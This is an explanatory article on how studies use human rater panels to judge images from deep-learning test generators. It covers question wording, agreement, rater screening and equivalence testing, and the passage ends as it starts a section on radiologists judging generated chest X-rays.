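# Human panels as judges of generated test images: study design, agreement and safety evidence

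## Why generated test images need human judges

An image-recognition model takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually measure its accuracy as the share of correct answers on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures kept out of its training. But labelled pictures cost money, and a test set may contain few of the awkward cases that occur in use. Since the late 2010s, software engineers have therefore built test generators, tools that produce new images meant to make a model fail. The model being tested is called the system under test.

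A generator can log a failure for every image it makes, but most of those failures may be wrong because the program doesn't check what the images show. Researchers therefore show each image to a panel of several human raters, combine their answers into one verdict, and count a failure only if the verdict supports it.

### How a test generator works

Suppose a tester wants to know when a system that reads handwritten digits mistakes a 5 for something else. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The generator changes a latent vector rather than editing pixels directly. A latent vector is a list of numbers that a generative model turns into an image. One of the paper's digit generators uses 100 numbers, and another uses 16,384. Small changes to these numbers produce a slightly different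 image.

The search begins with a seed, a latent vector that yields a 5. If the system already misreads the seed image, the generator drops it, since the point is to find a small change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Otherwise it makes 25 variants by adding random noise to the seed vector, draws an image from each, and scores the images:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_5(x) - \max_{i \neq 5} \sigma_i(x)$$

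Here $\sigma_i(x)$ is the system's confidence that image $x$ shows the digit $i$. With invented numbers, the seed might get 0.90 for 5 and 0.07 for 6, a fitness of 0.83. The generator keeps the ten vectors with the lowest fitness, splices pairs of them together, adds fresh noise and scores the results. If a round brings no progress, it doubles the size of the noise. Suppose that some rounds later an image gets 0.46 for 5 and 0.49 for 6. Its fitness is −0.03, and the negative value means that the system classifies the image as a 6. The generator stops, saves the image and logs a misclassification, with 5 as the expected digit and 6 as the predicted one. If it finds no misclassification in 250 rounds, it stops working on that seed.

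Other generators keep this outline and change the way they alter the seed. Mimicry, the tool that Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) present in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, makes use of the system's second guess. If the runner-up for a given 5 is 6, Mimicry takes the latent vector of a 6 and blends it in:

$$w' = \kappa\, w_5 + (1-\kappa)\, w_6$$

It sets a separate weight $\kappa$ for each layer of the vector and searches for blends at which the system assigns equal confidence to 5 and 6. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* by Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) uses a much simpler loop. The loop lowers a single setting, which pulls the image towards the generator's average, and stops at the first step where the prediction changes.

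### The expected label is an assumption

The "expected 5" in the log is the seed image's label. The generator carries it over to the altered image without checking that the image still shows a 5. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe it as standard practice in the field to start from an image with a known label, make changes that are supposed to be too small to affect the label, and assume it still applies.

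Mimicry's formula shows how that can go wrong. With every weight at 1, the result is the original 5, and with every weight at 0, it is a 6. The system's answer changes somewhere in between, and so does a human reader's, but not necessarily at the same point. The generator measures only the point where the system's answer changes.

Even the seed image can be doubtful. Some generators encode a real test image whose label people already trust. Others ask a generative model to draw a 5 from scratch, and then the only check on the seed is that the system under test classifies it as a 5, even though the test is meant to find that system's errors. Merabishvili and colleagues show a seed that people judged invalid although the system classified it as intended. After the alteration, people could recognise the image but the system misclassified it.

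The assumption is written out in *VLTest* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about pictures. Let $A(s)$ be the set of correct answers for a test input $s$, let $s_0$ be the seed, and let $M(s)$ be the model's answer in a standard form. The test relies on the rule

$$A(s) = A(s_0) \implies M(s) \in A(s_0)$$

If altering an input leaves its correct answers unchanged, the model's answer should still be among them. But an alteration can also change the correct answers, so *VLTest* treats a mismatch as only a candidate failure until a separate check confirms that the input is valid and its correct answer is unchanged.

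Now let someone open the saved image, the one with "expected 5, got 6" beside it. They may find any of these:

- A 5, perhaps with a lower stroke that curls most of the way round. People read it as a 5 without trouble. The system is wrong, and this is a true failure.
- A 6. The curl has closed. The image is a perfectly good digit and the system has read it correctly; the error lies in the expected label.
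- A scribble that nobody would call a digit. There is no correct answer, so the system cannot have missed it.

A test generator records every misclassification the same way, whether or not the image is valid and still shows what was intended. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as a deviation from the expected outcome, and by the generator's records all of these images meet that definition. Human judges can accept far fewer of them. In one of Maryam and colleagues' runs on handwritten digits, the generator produced a misclassification from all 87 usable seeds, but people judged only 35 of the 87 images valid, and only 12 of those still showed the intended digit.

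This problem may be worse when the system under test is better. If the alterations have turned a 5 into a 6, a good system will classify it as a 6, and the generator will stop and log a failure. A weak system would probably have misclassified the image earlier, while it was still a 5. Consistent with this, Riccio and Tonella report that in their earlier work, images that made a high-quality system fail were more likely to be invalid than images that made a low-quality system fail.

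### Validity, label preservation and realism

Validity, label preservation and realism all matter in a generated test image, and an image can have some of these properties without the others. An image is valid if people can confidently assign it a label from the system's task. It preserves its label if it still shows the class it was meant to show. Its realism is how much it looks like a real photograph or recording.

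The clean 6 in the example is valid but has lost its label. Riccio and Tonella found the same problem in generated house numbers. One tool's images looked like real photographs of house numbers but often showed a different digit from the original; in one that began as a 5, raters saw a 1. A realistic image can also be invalid, as a sharp, ordinary photograph of a car is for a system that names animals. A heavily edited picture of a dog can look absurd but still be valid and keep its label, because it is plainly a dog. This definition excludes only one combination, an invalid image that preserves its label, because an image that people cannot label has no label to preserve.

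There is some disagreement about whether a test image must be realistic to be valid. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, write that people may recognise the object in a cartoon-like image, but that such images are "arguably not valid test inputs". On that view, a cartoon pizza is a bad test even though its label is still correct. This is reasonable if the system will only ever see photographs, because a mistake on a cartoon is then weak evidence of how it will perform in use. But realism is a matter of degree (their raters score it from 1 to 5), so making it part of validity requires someone to choose a cut-off. It also makes rejections ambiguous, because the tester cannot tell whether the rater failed to recognise the object or found the image unrealistic. It seems better to ask raters about recognition and realism separately.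 Testers who care about realism can still filter on it afterwards.

If people read an altered image of a 5 as an 8 and the system answers 6, the system is wrong whether the correct label is 5 or 8. Riccio and Tonella's count of "true misclassifications" still excludes the image, because people no longer see a 5. The image could still serve as a test if the tester replaced the expected label with the one people gave.

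### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the correct answer for judging a test result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is how to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. It hardly arises for a program that squares numbers, because a second program can check that the output $o$ for input $i$ satisfies $o = i^2$. The problem is harder in machine learning, where *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, points to the probabilistic nature of many learning algorithms. Generated images pose a more basic difficulty because no known formula takes in pixels and returns what the picture shows, which is why recognition models have to be trained.

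An ordinary program can reject invalid input, as when a square-root function for real numbers raises an error for a negative number. An image classifier has no such check and accepts any image of the right size. The best-known collection of handwritten digits uses greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of grey. This format allows $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. Nearly all of them look like static, but a digit classifier will return a digit for every one.

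The few that are digits differ from the rest because people recognise them as digits. Riccio and Tonella accordingly define a valid input as one that human experts in the domain can recognise and confidently label. This is the main reason people became the reference. If validity means human recognition, asking people measures it directly, while a program's results have to be compared with human judgements. Programs are still commonly used as substitutes. For instance, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, use an object detector to discard generated images in which it cannot find the intended object.

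Barr and colleagues give a different reason for relying on people. They write that the human remains the final source of oracle information when specifications and partial rules are not enough. They also mention, as a philosophical option, treating human oracles as correct by definition, which makes correctness a subjective human assessment. This is close to true for a machine-drawn digit. Someone who writes a 5 by hand can be asked which digit they meant, but a generated image has no writer to ask, and there seems to be no fact about which digit it is beyond how readers interpret it.

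A single reader may hurry, click the wrong button, or have learned to write digits in another country. One answer is therefore best treated as a noisy measurement of how competent people in general would read the image, so studies collect more than one.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A panel makes a false acceptance when it passes an invalid or relabelled image as a good test, and a false rejection when it throws out a good test image. Write $D(x)$ for "the panel passes image $x$" and $G(x)$ for "image $x$ really is a good test". Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness for oracles in general. Applied to panels, soundness is $D(x) \Rightarrow G(x)$, which every false acceptance violates, and completeness is $G(x) \Rightarrow D(x)$, which every false rejection violates. Barr and colleagues add that the ideal oracle $G$ is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases,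 so a study can only estimate how often its panel errs.

Raters can make two kinds of error, with different consequences. If they accept a 6 as a valid 5, the tester reports a failure that never happened, and developers who retrain on the image teach the system to call a 6 a 5. If they reject a crooked but readable 5, a real failure goes unreported and the system looks better than it is.

A panel's total can be nearly right even when the panel passes bad images and rejects good ones. For example, a panel might judge 100 logged failures, of which 40 are true failures on good images and 60 come from bad images. If it wrongly passes 6 of the bad images and wrongly rejects 8 of the good ones, it reports 38 true failures, close to the actual 40, despite misjudging 14 images. That may be accurate enough for comparing two generators, but not for choosing which images to fix the system on.

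Errors are also more likely here than in ordinary labelling work. The generator stops where the system's answer changes from 5 to 6, and a shape near the system's boundary between two digits will often be ambiguous to people too.

### The parts of a panel study

Researchers who use a panel as their oracle first decide what to ask the raters, who might have to name the digit they see or only say whether the image shows a 5. They then choose the raters, who may be crowd workers or experts, and usually add a way to exclude careless ones. Next they need an aggregation rule to turn several answers into one verdict. If three raters look at the altered image and answer 5, 5 and 6, it counts as a true failure under a majority rule but not under a unanimity rule.

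After collecting the answers, researchers calculate inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same answer, often corrected for the agreement they would reach by chance. The number of images and the number of raters per image limit how precisely a study can estimate quantities such as the share of true failures, and they largely determine its cost. A tester may report the verdicts as they stand, extend them to unrated images, or cite them to support a claim that the system is safe. When verdicts support a safety claim, each false rejection leaves a real failure out of the evidence.

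## What raters are asked and how the wording shapes the answer

When asked which digit they see, a rater may say that the altered 5 whose lower stroke curls most of the way round is a 6. If asked instead whether the picture shows a 5, the same rater may look again, notice the straight top bar and say yes. Both answers are honest, but the tester discards the image after the first answer and reports a true failure after the second.

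Studies of generated test images have used four kinds of question. Raters pick one class from a list, tick every class they recognise, say whether a named class is present, or compare two images.

### Picking one class from a list

Riccio and Tonella had 220 crowd workers classify images, with two workers per image. For handwritten digits, raters chose from 0 to 9 or "Not a handwritten digit", and the form for house numbers had the same layout. The images came from five generators. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers patches of the picture, DLFuzz adds faint noise, Sinvad adds random numbers to a latent vector, Feature Perturbations alters values inside the generative model, and DeepJanus moves the control points of a line drawing of the digit. Each generator made 100 images for each digit task, and all but DeepJanus also made 20 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

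An image counted as valid if both raters assigned it a class, and it dropped out if they disagreed about validity. Label preservation is the share of valid images that still showed the starting class, which was always 5 for the digit tasks and pizza for ImageNet. Each cell gives validity, then label preservation, in per cent:

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
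| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

This format can distinguish a clean 6 from a scribble. The digit forms also did not show raters the expected label or the system's answer. The images themselves may still have given a hint, because every digit had started as a 5 and the study spread 1,080 images over 110 surveys, or about ten per rater. Someone who has just named several 5s may read the next doubtful shape as another 5.

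Validity requires a confident label, but the form had no question about confidence. A rater torn between 5 and 6 had to pick one, and that answer looked the same as one given without hesitation.

A form can't hold 1,000 classes, so for ImageNet Riccio and Tonella cut the list to four options: the expected class, the class the system had predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects". Only the expected and predicted classes are named, so a rater who would otherwise have said "some kind of flatbread" may well choose pizza. "Another real-world object" is also hard to score because it covers both a bagel, which is an ImageNet class, and a giraffe, which is not, although only the bagel makes a valid test image.

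For every generator, at least 83% of ImageNet images kept their label, compared with an average of 38% for house numbers. The short list may explain some of that gap, but the ImageNet images were also larger, and the samples were tiny. Sinvad's 83% is five images out of six.

Maryam and colleagues used the same format with 364 raters, again two per image, to compare three kinds of generative model. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) learn to compress images and rebuild them, generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained against a detector of fakes, and diffusion models turn noise into a picture step by step. The table gives the results for the larger of two noise settings. Each cell shows the number of logged failures, how many of those images raters judged valid, and how many of the valid images kept their label.

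| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

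In total, of 1,104 logged failures, 687 were valid images and 363 still showed the intended class. Human raters therefore confirmed about a third of the failures.

The ImageNet list was better here. Its eleven options were the expected class, the eight classes that the system predicted most often, and the same two catch-alls. On the CIFAR-10 form, the ten classes were all animals or vehicles, and the only way to reject an image was "Not a real-world object", so someone who saw a chair had no correct option. They could call the chair unreal or pick whichever animal it most resembled, and a tester can't tell from the answers how many people did either.

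### How the options suggest an answer

Psychologists have directly tested how answer options affect responses, using images much stranger than most generated test images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed participants patterns that look like nonsense to people but that image-recognition networks classify as familiar objects. Participants guessed the network's label more often than chance, even for images that others had described as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

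Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed those data. Zhou and Firestone had found that close to 90% of participants beat chance in the experiments with 48 labels to choose from, but beating chance required only two matches out of 48. When Dujmović and colleagues averaged over images instead, participants matched the network on 10% of them with 48 labels and 74% with two.

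Some of this difference is luck, since a blind guess succeeds half the time with two labels and 2% of the time with 48. A standard correction assumes that people recognise a share $k$ of the images and guess at random among the $n$ labels for the rest. The share of matches $p$ is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{p - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

If that fully explained the answers, $k$ would be about the same for both lists, but it is 48% with two labels and 8% with 48. People probably ruled out labels that obviously didn't fit instead of guessing at random, and on a short list that often leaves only the "right" one.

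Dujmović and colleagues then tested this by giving two groups of 100 people four labels for each of ten images. One group saw the network's label among three labels drawn at random, and matched the network 49.8% of the time. For the other group, the three alternatives shared some visible feature with the image. For instance, the network classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group matched the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% expected by chance, so changing the wrong answers removed nearly all of the apparent recognition.

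The effect on a normal panel is probably smaller, because most test images are easier to read than these and most forms let a rater reject the image. But a panel matters most for images that are hard to read, and for those the result is worrying. If the other options look nothing like the picture, raters will tend to choose the expected label, and the panel will wrongly accept some images. The form should therefore include options that look similar, such as a potpie and a plate for an image that may or may not show a pizza, rather than a school bus.

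Maryam and colleagues took the competing labels from the system's own frequent mistakes, which is convenient but may not be the best source. Zhou and Firestone also tried using the network's second choice, but Dujmović and colleagues object that this need not be the alternative people are most likely to choose. It seems safer to ask a few people what else the picture could be and build the list from their answers.

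### Ticking every class that applies

Mimicry searches for images near the system's decision boundary between two classes, so its developers had good reason to let raters select more than one class. Weißl and colleagues drew ten images at random per generator from each of five datasets. They showed raters some original pictures to familiarise them with the classes, then asked them to select every class they could recognise, or "Not applicable" if they recognised none. Each dataset had about 20 usable raters. The table gives validity (the share of answers that named any class) and label preservation, both as percentages of all answers.

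| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97 / 46 | 79 / 36 | 83 / 69 |
| Items of clothing | 94 / 42 | 76 / 27 | 82 / 27 |
| House numbers | 87 / 24 | 67 / 13 | 79 / 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 / 47 | 59 / 26 | – |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71 / 19 | 71 / 24 | – |

A rater who sees both a 5 and a 6 can say so on this form, which is useful because an image that most people read both ways is weak evidence that the system is wrong. However, the published results don't use this information. Weißl and colleagues report how often raters saw the original class, how often they saw the generator's target class, and the sum of the two. Suppose that ten people look at an image, and five tick only 5 while the other five tick only 6. With another image, five tick both 5 and 6 while the other five tick 8. If every tick counts, both images score 50% for the original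 class, 50% for the target class and 100% validity. The raters disagree about both images, but some of them find the second one ambiguous, and none of them find the first one ambiguous.

Counting an image as valid when a rater ticks any class is also a lenient test. On ImageNet, raters ticked at least one class in 71% of answers about Mimicry's images, but ticked the original or target class in at most 25%. So at least 46% of the answers named only other animals on the list. The ten classes included three sharks, two rays, a cock and a hen. Perhaps Mimicry's blends looked like other animals, or perhaps raters could see a shark but didn't know which kind, and the form gave them no way to say so.

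### Asking whether a named class is present

Weissl and colleagues used a more direct question to evaluate HyNeA, their newer generator, which steers a diffusion model towards images that make a system fail. For each image, raters said whether an instance of a named class was present (Yes, No or Unsure) and scored realism from 1 to 5. Two separate groups, with 11 and 9 usable raters, each judged a different batch of 22 generated images. Each batch had ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, a package containing Maryam and colleagues' diffusion-based generator.

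The published label-preservation scores are 0.787 for HyNeA, 0.287 for Mimicry and 0.463 for GIFTbench. The paper defines this score as the share of images that raters judge to keep their label, but the numbers fit a slightly different calculation. With $Y$ for the number of Yes answers, $U$ for Unsure and $N$ for all answers, they match

$$\text{score} = \frac{Y + \tfrac{1}{2}U}{N}$$

The published standard deviations match as well, so it is very likely that an Unsure counted as half a Yes. Working backwards gives these counts:

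| Generator | Yes | Unsure | No | Share of Yes | Realism (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 155 | 5 | 40 | 77.5% | 0.750 |
| Mimicry | 50 | 15 | 135 | 25.0% | 0.388 |
| GIFTbench | 17 | 3 | 20 | 42.5% | 0.438 |

HyNeA is clearly ahead whether or not unsure answers get half credit. Giving half credit is still a strange choice, because it most helps the generators that confuse raters most. The GIFTbench row also deserves caution because it is based on four images.

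A yes/no question is quick and works for any number of classes because raters don't need a list to choose from. It measures little besides label preservation. A rater asked whether a picture shows a 5 will answer no for both a clean 6 and a scribble, so the tester can't tell the two cases apart from the answers.

Asking whether a picture contains a given class also tells raters which answer the tester hopes for. ImageNet's creators, for example, collected photographs by searching for a class name and then asked crowd workers to select the pictures that contained that class. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, repeated this task on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, but with about 14 candidate labels per picture rather than one. Even for pictures of a single object, raters as a group often accepted several labels that could not all be true. ImageNet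 has 24 breeds of terrier, and a rater who sees a terrier and one breed name, without knowing that the other 23 are options, has little reason to object. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that raters asked this kind of question are ineffective at filtering out errors.

The verdict on a generated test image can therefore depend on whether the tester asks about the expected label or the one the system predicted. Suppose the expected label is "tiger shark" and the system predicts "great white shark". If the tester asks whether the picture shows a tiger shark, many people will say yes, and the tester will record a true failure. If the tester asks about a great white shark instead, many of the same people will also say yes, and the tester will count the system's prediction as correct. Tsipras and colleagues found that non-experts were largely unable to tell the labels predicted by recent models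 from the official ones.

Tsipras and colleagues' remedy has two steps. Raters first judge each candidate label separately, which usually leaves fewer than five labels that many people accept. New raters then see the remaining labels side by side, choose one for each distinct object and say which object is the main one. The study found that more than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from several ImageNet classes. In 650 of those 2,156 pictures, most raters chose a main object other than the one in the official label. A yes/no question about the expected class would miss this. If the expected class is pizza, but the picture also shows a wine bottle and the system answers "wine bottle", raters will confirm that there is a pizza, and the system's reasonable answer will be counted as a failure.

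*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023), a study of ambiguous images, varied the question between tasks. In one task, people checked whether a label was present in an image, with 19 raters for each of 10,668 image-label pairs. In another, people learned that a machine had given the image this label and said whether they thought the machine was correct, with 14 raters for each of 8,326 pairs. Someone looking at a painted bird might deny that a bird is present and still think that "bird" was a fair answer. The second wording also reveals the machine's answer, so people who trust or distrust machines may respond to that as well as to the picture.

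An Unsure option helps only if raters know when to use it. In HyNeA's survey, raters could have chosen it because the picture was garbled or because they didn't know what an electric ray looks like. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), a project to relabel the ImageNet validation pictures, defined when to use each answer. Five raters per task looked at one picture with up to eight candidate labels. For each label, they answered yes if they were 95% sure it was present, no if they were 95% sure it was absent, and maybe otherwise. Few people can tell 90% confidence from 95%, but raters given this instruction at least know that yes means more than "probably".

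### Comparing two images

Lane-keeping software for cars outputs a steering angle, so raters can't be asked to choose from a list of classes. Researchers who used diffusion models to restyle simulator images, such as by showing the same road at dusk or in a forest, instead gave raters two pictures. They asked whether both showed the same road, considering its shape and the direction of the turn. After screening, 35 people remained across this survey and a second one on realism.

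At least two thirds of participants gave the same answer for 87 of the 108 pairs, judging 64 to show the same road and 23 to show different roads. These figures don't measure how often restyling works, because the researchers picked half of the pairs from images that an automatic check had rejected.

Comparison suits changes that should leave one thing alone, and the instruction tells raters what that thing is. But raters can use the original picture to interpret the changed one, and the software won't have the original. After seeing a clear bend in one picture, a rater can find the same bend in a murky version that nobody could read on its own. Raters may also overlook changes they weren't told to look for, such as an added pedestrian, which leaves the road's shape intact but changes what the car should do. The researchers avoided a related problem by leaving out changes such as snowfall,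 since a slippery road may call for different steering even when it bends the same way.

In their realism survey, raters scored a mix of 54 restyled images, 18 plain simulator images and 18 real driving photographs from 1 to 5. The real photographs show what score these raters give a perfectly realistic image, and other studies could copy this design. HyNeA's survey had no such reference among its 22 generated images. Its realism score of 0.75 corresponds to about 4 out of 5, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether the same raters would have given a real photograph of a shark 4.2 or 5.

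### Image size and viewing time

Raters' answers may also depend on how large the picture is and how long they can look at it. House-number images measure 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of a desktop icon, and Riccio and Tonella suggest that this low resolution explains why validity was 15 points lower for house numbers than for handwritten digits. Some raters will miss details if the tester shows such an image at its true size. Enlarging the image turns it into coloured squares, and smoothing the squares produces a picture that the system never received.

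Higher resolution can also hide damage to an image. Weißl and colleagues suggest that Sinvad had higher label preservation on ImageNet because its blurred 128 by 128 pixel images kept enough visual cues for people to identify the original class.

The generator studies describe online surveys and mention no time limit. With unlimited time, people can work out shapes that they would miss at a glance. This is fine for testing a system that reads archived forms, but it may set the standard for a readable image too low for a system that has to recognise a pedestrian from a moving car. In that case, the tester should at least record how long each answer took.

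### Why two studies disagree about Sinvad

Two of these studies evaluated Sinvad on handwritten digits. Riccio and Tonella reported that all of its images were valid, while Weißl and colleagues reported 79%. The wording might explain the difference, since one study had raters pick a class and the other had them tick all that applied.

The percentages don't have the same denominator, however. Riccio and Tonella removed images on which the two raters disagreed, and Weißl and colleagues averaged over individual answers. Riccio and Tonella's counts make it possible to undo the removal, if each dropped image had one rater who called it valid and one who called it invalid:

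| Sinvad's validity | Riccio and Tonella, as published | Riccio and Tonella, per answer | Weißl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 98% | 79% |
| House numbers | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| ImageNet | 60% | 55% | 71% |

The adjustment closes nearly half of the gap for house numbers but hardly any of it for handwritten digits. On ImageNet, the gap is in the opposite direction, and the adjustment widens it. A simple effect of wording should push all three results in the same direction, so something else must also be affecting them.

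Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Riccio and Tonella looked for images that the system misclassified, while Weißl and colleagues looked for images on which it was evenly split between two classes, where people are often unsure too. The studies tested different networks, and one started every digit from a 5 while the other used all ten digits. On ImageNet, Riccio and Tonella fitted Sinvad with a GAN and Weißl and colleagues ran it with a VAE, so the "Sinvad" results come from different tools. The 79% figure is also based on only ten images, so two unreadable ones would be enough to produce the whole gap for handwritten digits.

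Label preservation has the same problem. For handwritten digits, the published figures are 58% and 36%, but the 58% is a share of valid images and Sinvad's 36% is a share of all answers. Dividing the 36% by Sinvad's validity rate of 79% gives 46%, which reduces the difference from 22 points to 12.

HyNeA's survey includes images from two older generators, whose scores can be compared with those in their original studies. The comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of wording, because Weissl and colleagues also changed the systems under test and Mimicry's search objective. If naming the expected class encourages people to say yes, both generators should have scored higher in HyNeA's survey. Mimicry did, with 25% Yes answers against 19% for ImageNet in its own study. The diffusion generator from Maryam and colleagues scored lower, with 42.5% Yes answers, whereas in its original study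 109 of its 160 pizza and teddy-bear images (68%) were valid and kept their label.

None of these studies gave the same images to different raters with different wording, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from other factors. The best evidence that wording matters is still the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, which kept the images the same and changed only the answer options.

### A set of questions for the digit example

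For the altered 5, the tester should show the image alone, without the original, the expected label or the system's answer. The batch should include images that started from all ten digits, in random order, along with some untouched handwritten ones. For each image, raters answer two questions:

1. "Which digit do you see? If it could be more than one, tick each of them." The options are 0 to 9 and "This is not a digit".
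2. "How sure are you?" The options are "Sure: I would expect to be right about at least 19 out of 20 pictures like this one" and "Not sure".

After raters have finished all the images, they can go through them again to judge realism, answering "How much does this look like a digit that someone wrote by hand?" from 1 to 5. Asking this later keeps them from marking an ugly but readable digit as unreadable. The scores for the unmodified digits provide a baseline for real handwriting.

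The tester compares the answers with the log only afterwards. For an image logged as "expected 5, got 6", one rater's answers would count like this:

| Rater's answer | Valid? | Label preserved? | What it says about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, sure | Yes | Yes | It made a mistake |
| 6, sure | Yes | No | It was right |
| 8, sure | Yes | No | It was wrong, but the test no longer shows a 5 |
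| 5 and 6, or not sure | Not for this rater | Unclear | Nothing yet |
| Not a digit | No | – | Nothing |

This takes longer than asking "Is this a 5?", and a tester with thousands of images may prefer the shorter question. A pilot can show how much accuracy would be lost by using it. The tester takes 50 images, assigns raters at random to one wording or the other, and compares the results. If 60% of answers to the long form are a confident 5 and 75% of answers to the short form are yes, then the short form is leading raters to accept images that they would not have confidently called a 5 unprompted.

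## Choosing, screening and training the raters

Almost any adult can tell whether an altered image of a 5 still shows a 5, so a tester who recruits strangers online for this task mainly needs to check that they are paying attention. Raters judging generated chest X-rays also need to know what a real one should look like, and most people don't.

### What crowd workers and experts can judge

Studies of generated test images mostly use crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through an online platform. Crowd workers are suitable for judging digits, house numbers and everyday objects. Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity requires experts, and nearly every literate person qualifies as one for handwritten digits.

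It is harder to say whether crowd workers can judge ImageNet images. They know what a pizza looks like, but Weißl and colleagues' raters also had to tell three kinds of shark apart. A tester can check this cheaply by showing the crowd unmodified photographs from the same classes. If raters can name only 60% of the real sharks, a low score for generated sharks is weak evidence about the generator.

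Some evidence suggests that crowds give repeatable answers about everyday content. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, had 249 people judge whether 8,295 generated images matched their text prompts. They closely followed the method of an earlier study, and two image generators appeared in both. Raters accepted 53% of the first generator's images in the new study and 57% in the old one. For the second generator, the figures were 79% and 77%. But two crowds can also agree because they make the same mistake, for example if most people take every ray for a stingray.

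None of these studies gave a crowd and a group of experts the same generated images with known answers. The closest comparison comes from microscopy.

### Eleven experts and an equivalence test

In *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy*, Koddenbrock, Rapp and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to generate microscope images of microtubules, thin protein filaments in cells. They wanted training data for software that traces the filaments, but a tester could use their panel design for test images.

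In each trial, an expert saw a real image beside a generated one and clicked on the one they thought was real. The study used 33 images of each kind. The model generated its images from the filament layouts of the real ones, so the experts couldn't use layout to tell them apart. Eleven experts did ten trials each and got 56 of 110 right, or 50.9%.

A score near 50% can mean that experts can't tell the images apart, or only that the study was too small to notice that they can. An equivalence test separates these possibilities. The researchers decided beforehand that a true accuracy between 40% and 60% would count as close enough to guessing, and then tested both limits:

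- If the true accuracy were 60%, the experts would get 56 or fewer right only 3.3% of the time.
- If it were 40%, they would get 56 or more right only about 1% of the time.

Both probabilities are below 5%, so the result counts as positive evidence that the experts were close to guessing. The margin defines "close" as an accuracy of up to 60%, which means recognising 20% of the pairs and guessing on the rest, by the same correction for guessing as with lists of labels. The data put the upper limit slightly lower, at 58.6%, so the experts could have recognised about 17% of the pairs, or one fake in six, and still produced this result.

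A bigger problem is that careless clicking also gives 50%, so carelessness would help produce the result the researchers hoped for, whereas in most panels it spoils the result. They checked that experts didn't favour one side of the screen (46.4% of clicks were on the left) and took the median response time of 4.3 seconds as a sign of deliberation. That seems generous, since four seconds is plenty for a hasty click. Mixing in some fakes that experts ought to catch would have been more convincing. The researchers could have used images from an older program that draws microtubules by formula. Six experts in an earlier study had found those images measurably less realistic than real recordings. If the eleven experts had caught those fakes and missed the new ones, carelessness could not have been the reason.

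The pooled score also hides differences between people. The panel combined microscopists, who know what real recordings look like, with machine-learning researchers, who know what generated images tend to get wrong. Individual scores ran from 20% to 80%, but ten trials each are too few to interpret them. Even if all eleven raters had been guessing, there was a 46% chance that at least one would get eight or more right, so it would have been impossible to pick out a skilled expert. Someone who sees a difference but mistakes the fake for the real image will score below 50% and cancel out a colleague who gets it right.

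The trials ran on a public website, which also recorded 146 trials by anonymous visitors. Including these lowers overall accuracy to 47.7%, so the visitors must have scored about 45%. The experts had no detectable advantage over the visitors, although some visitors may also have been experts.

The experts judged only realism. Nobody asked them whether the filaments ran where the layout put them, which is what makes an image's label correct for filament-tracing software. Koddenbrock and colleagues checked this with a tracing program instead. On layouts from real images held out of training, the program's traces overlapped with the intended layout by a score of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. Two people tracing the same real image reach about 0.80. Some of the shortfall may be the program's own error, but an image can evidently pass for real without its label having been shown to be correct.

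### Two radiologists and some hidden real X-rays

In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) had experts compare three generators of chest X-rays. They asked the generators for images of patients whose combination of age, sex and race was missing from the training data.

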